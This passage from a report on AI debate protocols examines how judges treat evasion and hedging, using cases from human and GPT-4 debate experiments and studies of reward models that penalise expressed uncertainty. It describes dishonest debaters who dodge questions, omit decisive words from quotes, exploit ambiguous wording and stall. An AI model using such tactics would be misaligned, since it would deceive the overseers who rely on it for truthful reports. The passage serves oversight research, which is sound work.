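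The honest debater mistakenly placed the emeralds on Jupiter instead of Mars. When the opponent pointed this out, the honest debater conceded at once, said they had read the passage too quickly, and argued that the location didn't affect the answer. The judge still asked them to explain "the lie". The honest debater conceded again, and the judge voted against them for being caught in a second flat-out lie.

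It isn't clear what the judge counted as the first lie. It may have been the quote about the creatures not being ferocious, which the judge had earlier suspected the honest debater of misusing. Or the judge may have counted the emeralds twice, once for each admission. Either way, the judge treated a misreading as deception. Michael and colleagues cite this debate as an example of an honest debater who misread the story.

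The judge had also asked both sides to connect their arguments to the "joke" in the title. The honest debater said the story didn't really discuss a joke, and suggested the title referred to the irony of the hero's mistaken expectations. The dishonest debater's reply never mentioned the joke, but the honest debater got no visible credit for answering.

The honest debater in "Stalemate in Space" would probably have done better to concede, but the one in "Jupiter's Joke" conceded and lost anyway. Both made a false statement that gave the opponent something to attack. The dishonest debater in "Jupiter's Joke" made a vaguer case and blamed its gaps on the story, which left less to disprove.

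### How often it decides a debate

The nearest thing to a count comes from the causes that Michael and colleagues assigned to wrong verdicts. They tagged 21% of the wrongly judged debates between people with "lack of clash", meaning that the honest debater didn't respond to the other one. With about 24 wrong verdicts in all, this tag probably covers five debates:

5/154 ≈ 3% of all debates between people.

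With so few cases, chance alone would allow a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 7%.

This 3% is an inference from rounded percentages, and it doesn't measure how often judges wrongly punish honest debaters for evasion. The 24 debates have about 58 tags, or 2.4 each, so a debate tagged for too little clash may have been lost for another reason. The tag refers to ignoring the opponent's arguments, which a debater can do while answering every question from the judge. The judge may also never have noticed the missing response, or noticed it without thinking it evasive.

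The figure also leaves out milder penalties. If a judge would have given the right answer 99% but gives it 80% because the honest debater seemed shifty, the verdict is still correct and nobody tags it, but the judge and the honest debater each lose about 0.3 points under the scoring rule. The tag doesn't measure how risky it is to ignore an argument either, because nobody counted the honest debaters who did so and won. For the same reason, the 3% can't be compared with the 27% error rate in the earlier invented example, which applied only to debates where one side had failed to answer.

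Another tag, "overweights honest debater style", applies to 13% of the wrong verdicts, or about three debates. It means that the judge relied on superficial behaviour, which could include marking an honest debater down for sounding evasive or trusting a dishonest one who sounded frank. Between five and eight debates, or 3% to 5% of the total, carry at least one of the two tags, depending on how much the tags overlap.

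Honest debaters in this experiment seem to have lost more often by overlooking good evidence than by appearing to dodge questions. They overlooked good evidence in about 11 of the 24 debates.

### What hedging costs

An honest debater who isn't sure of a detail can hedge instead of guessing, but listeners may hold the hedge against them. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for this bias in datasets that record which of two texts was preferred. Developers use such data to train reward models, which score a language model's answers during training.

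Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the preferred ones. The gap is small, and the hedged texts may have been worse in other ways. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, so people favoured plain statements over both hedged and emphatic ones.

A reward model trained on such data had a much stronger preference. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities, each followed only by the opening phrase of an answer, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and uncertain ones −1.86. A debater trained with scores like these would learn to state doubtful claims without hedging, whichever side it was on.

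Language models acting as judges can make the same mistake even when they have the correct answer in front of them. For *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), researchers took 2,000 answers to factual questions and added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" without changing the content. Each judge model saw the question, a reference answer and the answer to be marked. These are the shares of GPT-4's correct answers that two of the judges accepted:

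| Judge | Plain answer | Confident wording | Uncertain wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |

The smaller model rejected more than half of the correct answers when they sounded unsure. It also rejected 87% of the wrong ones, up from 47%, so the uncertain wording pushed it towards "incorrect" whether or not the answer was right. The larger model's accuracy on correct answers fell by only three percentage points. All five models in the study reacted to the wording, the larger ones less so, which means a frontier judge in 2026 may show much less of this bias. A developer who uses a small, cheap model to judge debates has more reason to worry.

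The same study found that human judges marked answers on their correctness and ignored the wording. This need not conflict with the preference data, because choosing the better of two texts is a different task from marking an answer right or wrong. A debate judge usually can't check the answer directly, so they have more reason to pay attention to expressed doubt.

Distrusting an answer because it sounds uncertain isn't always a bias. When Zhou and colleagues had nine language models answer multiple-choice questions, 53% of the confidently worded answers were correct, compared with 32% of the uncertain ones. A judge with nothing else to go on should trust the uncertain answers less. But it is a mistake to treat doubt about one detail as a sign that the debater's whole case is false.

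Punishing hedges also encourages honest debaters to overstate what they know. Suppose, with invented figures, that a flat claim takes the judge to 75% for the honest debater's answer if it is right and to 10% if it is wrong, because the opponent exposes it and the judge thinks it was a lie. A hedged claim takes the judge to 60% either way. Under the logarithmic scoring used for debaters, and writing *p* for the chance that the claim is right, the flat version is better only if

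−0.42*p* − 3.32(1 − *p*) > −0.74,

which means that *p* has to be above about 0.89. If the judge gives no credit for a hedged claim and stays at 50%, the threshold falls to about 0.80. An honest debater who is 85% sure would then drop the hedge, and would be wrong 15% of the time. The honest debater in "Jupiter's Joke" made that kind of mistake. "I think the emeralds were on Jupiter" would have been just as wrong, but harder to call a lie.

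### When admitting doubt helps

Hedges can make a speaker's other statements more believable. Zhou and colleagues tested this with a trivia game in which an AI agent called Marvin suggested the capitals of little-known countries. Players scored a point for relying on a correct answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored nothing if they looked the answer up. Each version of the game had 25 players, who played 50 rounds and learned the result after each one.

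In one version, Marvin sounded confident when right and unsure when wrong. After about 20 rounds, players relied on 99% of the confident answers and about 1% of the uncertain ones. They made the right choice 97% of the time overall, although the researchers had excluded the worst-performing fifth of participants.

Two other versions included five badly worded answers in the first 20 rounds. In one, Marvin was sometimes unsure about correct answers, and players chose correctly only 66% of the time in the affected rounds but 98% of the time afterwards. In the other, Marvin was sometimes confident about wrong answers, and players chose correctly 76% of the time in the affected rounds and only 86% afterwards. Needless doubt lowered accuracy more at first, but players recovered from it more fully than from misplaced confidence.

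The benefit is easy to calculate. Suppose that 80% of an honest debater's claims are true and the judge can't tell which. The debater then starts to hedge the 30% they are least sure of, of which only 40% are true. The share of the remaining claims that are true becomes

(0.8 − 0.3 × 0.4)/0.7 ≈ 97%.

The judge can now rely much more on the flat claims, provided the decisive point is one of them. If the debater hedged that point, they have lost some support where it mattered most. The uncertain answers in the trivia game also gained no trust, and in the version with accurate wording they didn't deserve any more.

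Marvin also had no side to defend, whereas a dishonest debater can hedge a few harmless details to seem careful, then state the important falsehood without hedging. Players could learn how far to trust Marvin's wording because they saw the result of every answer, which a debate judge usually doesn't see.

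## Questions and judging rules that expose evasion

To catch evasion without punishing honest doubt, a judge needs questions that only an honest debater can answer easily. One judge in the New York University experiment found some while questioning a consultant about the story "Muck Man".

### The "Muck Man" consultancy

A changeling in this story is a person whose body doctors have rebuilt to suit another planet. The judge had to decide the main benefit of becoming one. The right answer was efficient labour and shorter prison sentences, but the consultant was defending the wrong one, superhuman powers.

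| Speech | What the judge had asked for | What the consultant gave | Judge's credence in the right answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 55% |
| 1 | Nothing yet | An opening case, including a quote about the "advantages of changeling bodies" | 40% |
| 2 | More on that quote, the case for the other answer, and what changelings are | Shorter sentences as a "secondary" benefit, and no definition | 50% |
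| 3 | The text around two quotes, and examples of powers | The words before the first quote, and examples such as gliding | 30% |
| 4 | What a changeling's adaptability means, and who is speaking in a quote | Short, direct answers | 45% |
| 5 | Whether people usually want to become changelings, and several other points | A statement that it is always voluntary | 25% |
| 6 | The gap between two named quotes, and who goes to these planets | A law from late in the gap, offering convicts their freedom | 35% |
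| 7 | Four gaps by position, in order of priority | The first gap with seven words missing, and parts of others | 60% |
| 8 | The first gap "COMPLETELY" | The seven words | 90% |
| 9 | A response to the judge's own account of the story | The main character's personal motives | 90% |

The consultant's opening included a quote about advantages that ended just before the decisive words. When the judge asked for the surrounding text, the consultant supplied only the words before the quote and said the whole paragraph was about changelings developing powers. A few lines later, the consultant called the same paragraph a transition that didn't say what changelings could do. The judge didn't point out the contradiction and moved 20 points towards the wrong answer.

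That passage in fact says that redesigned lungs let a man work more efficiently on Mars, which supports the right answer, and then says that "hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling". When the judge asked directly whether people usually wanted the procedure, the consultant replied that it was voluntary and quoted a law on informed consent. People can consent to something they don't want, so the consultant had answered a similar question instead. The judge's credence in the right answer fell to 25%, its lowest point, but the same speech also answered other questions, so this reply may not explain the whole drop.

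The judge then switched from asking what the story meant to asking for its text. The interface labelled each certified quote with its position in the story, so the judge could see where words were missing and ask for everything between positions 844 and 866. The consultant quoted the beginning and end of that passage, left out seven words in the middle, and summarised them as saying that few people wanted to become labourers. The quotes in that speech used about 320 of the 500 characters allowed, so the limit doesn't explain the omission. The judge noticed the gap and repeated the request.

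Those last two requests for text moved the judge about 1.4 bits towards the right answer, whereas an average round of human consultancy moved judges 0.01 bits. In a closing comment, the judge objected to the "dodginess around the quotes" and to the consultant's arguing from one character's motives when the question was about changelings in general.

The consultancy took nine speeches, compared with an average of four. After a deduction of 0.4 for the eight extra rounds, the judge scored about −0.55, which is better than the score of about −1.30 from stopping after the fourth speech. Carro and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues allowed three rounds in their consultancies, a limit that would have ended this one with the judge at 30%.

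Michael and colleagues describe the judge as particularly careful and the outcome as atypical for consultancies. Getting the hidden evidence out seems to have been the rare part, since judges were right about 60% of the time against dishonest consultants. The judge also had some luck, because the consultant had quoted the sentence right before the damaging one. A consultant who took quotes only from other parts of the story would have left no such gap to ask about.

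### The judges' own advice

The participants met regularly to review sessions that had gone wrong, and Michael and colleagues published the resulting advice. Much of it concerns consultancy, which was still new to the participants. The advice reflects what the participants thought worked, and the researchers didn't test it.

They advised judges to request text by position, as the "Muck Man" judge did. A consultant asked for evidence can say there is none or offer something weaker, but one asked for the words between two positions must either supply them or leave a visible gap. An honest consultant only has to copy the words, so failing to do so is much stronger evidence of dishonesty than a vague answer about a character's motives. A dishonest consultant may also fall into a contradiction when asked to explain the new text.

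The participants also suggested picking passages at random from parts of the story that the consultant hadn't covered. This works less well as a search than reading the text next to the consultant's own quotes, which is more likely to concern the question. In a story of average length, a random block of 500 characters has less than a 2% chance of containing a particular short clause, and eight blocks would find it about one time in eight.

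Another piece of advice was to put the rival story to the consultant. A consultancy has no opponent to do this, so the judge has to build the other side's case. A general request for contrary evidence is easy to deflect, but a specific account contains claims that the consultant must accept, deny or visibly ignore. The participants thought both honest and dishonest consultants would search harder for evidence against such an account, which gives a dishonest one more chances to slip up. If the judge's account is wrong, though, an honest consultant has to use space correcting it. In "Muck Man", the judge set out an account after the eighth speech and asked what was missing. The consultant's reply didn't address it, and the judge stayed at 90%.

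The participants warned that asking a consultant for evidence in favour of the other answer might not work. They suggested asking for evidence against it instead. A dishonest consultant then has to look for text that seems to contradict the truth, which may reveal something useful. But an honest consultant can't always provide such evidence either, as GPT-4's consultancy showed.

The participants' warning not to believe a debater merely for engaging also applies to "Muck Man". The consultant conceded from early on that shorter sentences were a benefit, numbered the replies to match the questions, and answered "No worries!" when the judge apologised for taking so long. The judge couldn't tell from any of this whether the consultant had supplied the requested words. For AI debaters, the participants added that a judge who isn't learning much should consider stopping with low confidence. Even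 good questions can't guarantee an answer, and the judge gives something up to ask each one.

### Keeping a list and requiring replies

The "Muck Man" judge asked early on what a changeling is. The consultant ran out of room before reaching the question and gave only a partial answer two speeches later. In the next speech, the consultant treated a quote about ordinary regeneration treatments, which gave people bulging biceps, as a description of changelings. The judge did not distinguish the two until after the eighth speech. A visible list of open questions, from which only the judge could remove items, would have kept the original question in view.

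Such a list hurts debaters who rely on the judge forgetting. Honest debaters lose little, because it also reminds them of questions they have overlooked. The judge does have to remove questions that rest on a misunderstanding. No published study seems to have tested such a list in debate. The nearest evidence comes from the mock political debate, in which showing the question on screen helped listeners remember what the speaker had dodged.

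An AI judge can keep a similar list. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) instructs its judge to follow each point of disagreement through the debate, note every argument a side left unanswered, and consider how much this weakens that side's case. The prompt is a practical model, but it isn't evidence that keeping the list improves verdicts.

A stricter rule could require debaters to answer every open question before saying anything else. Michael and colleagues suggest that future experiments let judges demand a response to every claim. A dishonest debater would then have to admit the point, lie, or write something conspicuously empty. The main drawback for honest debaters is that the replies take up space. The "Muck Man" judge eased this problem by telling the consultant to answer every question even without enough quote allowance to support each answer, which also meant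 that the quote limit no longer excused a missing answer.

If opponents can add questions too, they can ask many of them to use up the other side's space. Debaters already go to great lengths to exploit limits in American policy debate, a competitive format for schools and colleges. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a 2026 post by a former competitor, describes speakers reading at about 300 words a minute to fit in as many arguments as possible. Allowing each side only two open questions at a time would reduce the problem, though it would also limit an honest debater with three good questions.

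Few studies have tested the requirement to reply separately from other features of a debate. Rahman and colleagues reserved the second round of their consultancies for answering the judge's questions, but every consultancy included that round, so their results don't show what it added.

### Why precise claims led to ambiguous wording

OpenAI's physics team tried a stricter version of the required reply. Barnes and colleagues had each debater support an answer with two to four claims, all within 250 characters. The opponent then raised objections, and the debater had to concede or challenge each one. A conceded objection became part of the debater's argument, and one of the challenged objections became the subject of the next round. The judge decided the whole debate on the last round, which was meant to be about a claim narrow enough for a layperson to assess.

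Under these rules, a debater couldn't win by changing the subject. But the rules committed debaters only to their wording, so a dishonest debater could still wait to see which step the opponent attacked and then pick whichever meaning of the words protected it, as in the argument about the iceberg's displacement.

If a phrase had only two meanings, the honest debater could ask which one the other side intended, but phrases in the physics debates could have more. "The displacement due to the iceberg" might or might not include the air bubble, and might refer to the volume of ice below the waterline or the displacement caused by the iceberg's weight. "Weight" itself had two meanings, and the iceberg displaces air as well as water, so "displacement" was ambiguous too. Four two-way choices allow up to 16 combinations, and an answer that settles one choice may introduce new ambiguous words. Narrowing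 the debate to one claim also removed the surrounding argument, which might have shown the judge what the words meant.

Barnes and colleagues couldn't solve the problem by demanding even more precision, because honest debaters didn't have enough space to define every term. They instead proposed letting the opponent question separate copies of a debater, saved when each claim was made, so that no copy had information about which step was under attack. The opponent could then show the judge any inconsistent answers.

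Debaters could also mislead with precise, true claims that suggested a false conclusion, as Barnes and Christiano describe in *Debate update*, a follow-up to the physics experiments. An honest debater who could only challenge individual claims had nothing to object to. Barnes and Christiano therefore added another question to each round, asking which answer the claims supported, so that the honest debater could challenge the inference.

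Carro and colleagues dealt with ambiguity differently, by requiring each debater's arguments to follow a consistent general position on the topic. For example, a debater making a claim about 1970s American policy on supersonic aircraft also had to argue consistently that such aircraft had existed, or that they hadn't. The researchers worried that two AI debaters might otherwise use loose wording to say much the same thing. The rule makes it harder for a debater to fall back on a harmless meaning, and it hinders an honest debater little if the general position is true. They used the rule in both debate and consultancy, so comparing the two can't show whether it helped.

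### Allowing "I don't know"

A debater who must reply to everything needs to be able to say "I don't know". Otherwise the rule encourages honest debaters to guess, which they already have reason to do if judges penalise hedging. The judge could accept "I don't know" when it comes with a reason the opponent can check, such as which scenes the debater searched. Dishonest debaters could use the same reply, but the opponent might be able to show that their reason is false. If the debater in the freighter example says no scene shows when the captain found out about the fuel, the opponent can quote the scene that does.

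Some honest doubts don't fit a yes-or-no reply. Barnes and Christiano give the example of a very large number that a test can show isn't prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some value and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but can't say which. Barnes and Christiano changed their rules so that debaters could make one answer depend on another. The honest debater can then reject the argument as a whole without identifying the false claim, by answering that the first claim may be true, but that if it is, the second must be false.

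They also changed the scoring so that debaters could state probabilities without being punished for caution. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98%, and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the higher figure wins whenever the claim is true, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Under a logarithmic score, the expected results are

honest: 0.98 log₂(0.98) + 0.02 log₂(0.02) ≈ −0.14,

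dishonest: 0.98 log₂(0.9999) + 0.02 log₂(0.0001) ≈ −0.27,

so the honest debater does better on average. This protects warranted hedging, provided that someone can eventually establish whether the claim was true.

Allowing a reasoned "I don't know" has a limit that Barnes and Christiano couldn't remove. In their experiments, dishonest debaters could often build long arguments containing a mistake that neither side could find. The honest debater's best reply was that there must be an error somewhere. But a dishonest debater could say the same about a long, correct argument, and the judge had no reliable way to tell the two cases apart. Michael and colleagues didn't find such arguments to be a significant problem in their debates, perhaps because certified quotes settled many disputes. Neither team reports comparing debates that allowed a reasoned "I don't know" with debates that didn't.

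### Another round after a late evasion

Michael and colleagues proposed a compulsory extra round to deal with early stopping. A similar rule could cover late evasions. If the last speech leaves a listed question open, the debate would continue for one turn on that question alone. An honest debater could use the turn to provide evidence that hadn't fitted earlier, but a dishonest one could dodge again, so the judge would have to treat a second non-answer as more serious than the first.

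The ninth speech in "Muck Man" worked much like this extra turn. The judge was already at 90% but gave the consultant a chance to respond, with a penalty of 0.05 points. The response changed nothing, but it might have helped if the judge had misunderstood the story.

The debaters could instead give up points for the extra round. Barnes and Christiano introduced this rule because a dishonest debater could keep the debate from ending by repeatedly returning to the same question. After each round, both sides say whether they will give up a small part of their score to continue. If only one is willing, that debater chooses what to discuss next. Under the New York University scoring, an honest debater at 70% who expects another answer to raise this to 80% would gain about 0.19 points, and so should be willing to give up any smaller amount. A dishonest debater would lose points for each attempt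 to stall, but might still stall if they expected the delay to work.

*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* explains that competitive policy debaters can't introduce new arguments in their final speeches. A commenter who works on AI debate proposed a looser rule that allows new arguments only in the first speech or in direct response to something new. Either rule would stop a critic from agreeing with a solution and then attacking it in the last turn, but could also silence an honest debater who noticed a flaw late. These are suggestions rather than test results, and the same commenter thought that human formats had more to teach about how debate fails under pressure than about how to repair it.

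### Announcing a penalty

Participants in the New York University feedback sessions suggested telling an AI debater to "only reply with quotes or I'll vote against you". GPT-4 had already been told it would be disqualified immediately for misquoting the story, but its instructions set no penalty for ignoring a question or repeating a quote. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* mentions adding rules to an AI judge's prompt as a possible way to handle manipulative later turns, but leaves this for future work. None of this tests whether announcing a penalty for evasion makes debaters answer.

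The judge earns points for accurate credences, so a judge who still thinks an evasive debater is probably right would lose points by voting against them. This weakens the threat to do so. A designer could instead deduct points from the evasive debater's score without changing the verdict.

The freighter example gives an idea of how large the deduction would have to be. There, telling the truth scored −2.32 for the dishonest debater and dodging scored −1.32, so the deduction has to exceed one point before the truth becomes the better choice. But the debater can also lie. With the same scores as before for a successful and an exposed lie, and *q* again as the chance of exposure, the truth beats lying only if

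−2.32 > −0.74(1 − *q*) − 4.32*q*,

which means that *q* has to be above about 0.44. If opponents catch fewer lies than that, a large enough deduction turns dodges into lies, however clearly the judge announces it.

Honest debaters would also lose points whenever they misread a question or ran out of space. Exempting a reasoned "I don't know" would protect many of them, but it would also let dishonest debaters avoid questions without penalty unless the judge or opponent checked the reason.
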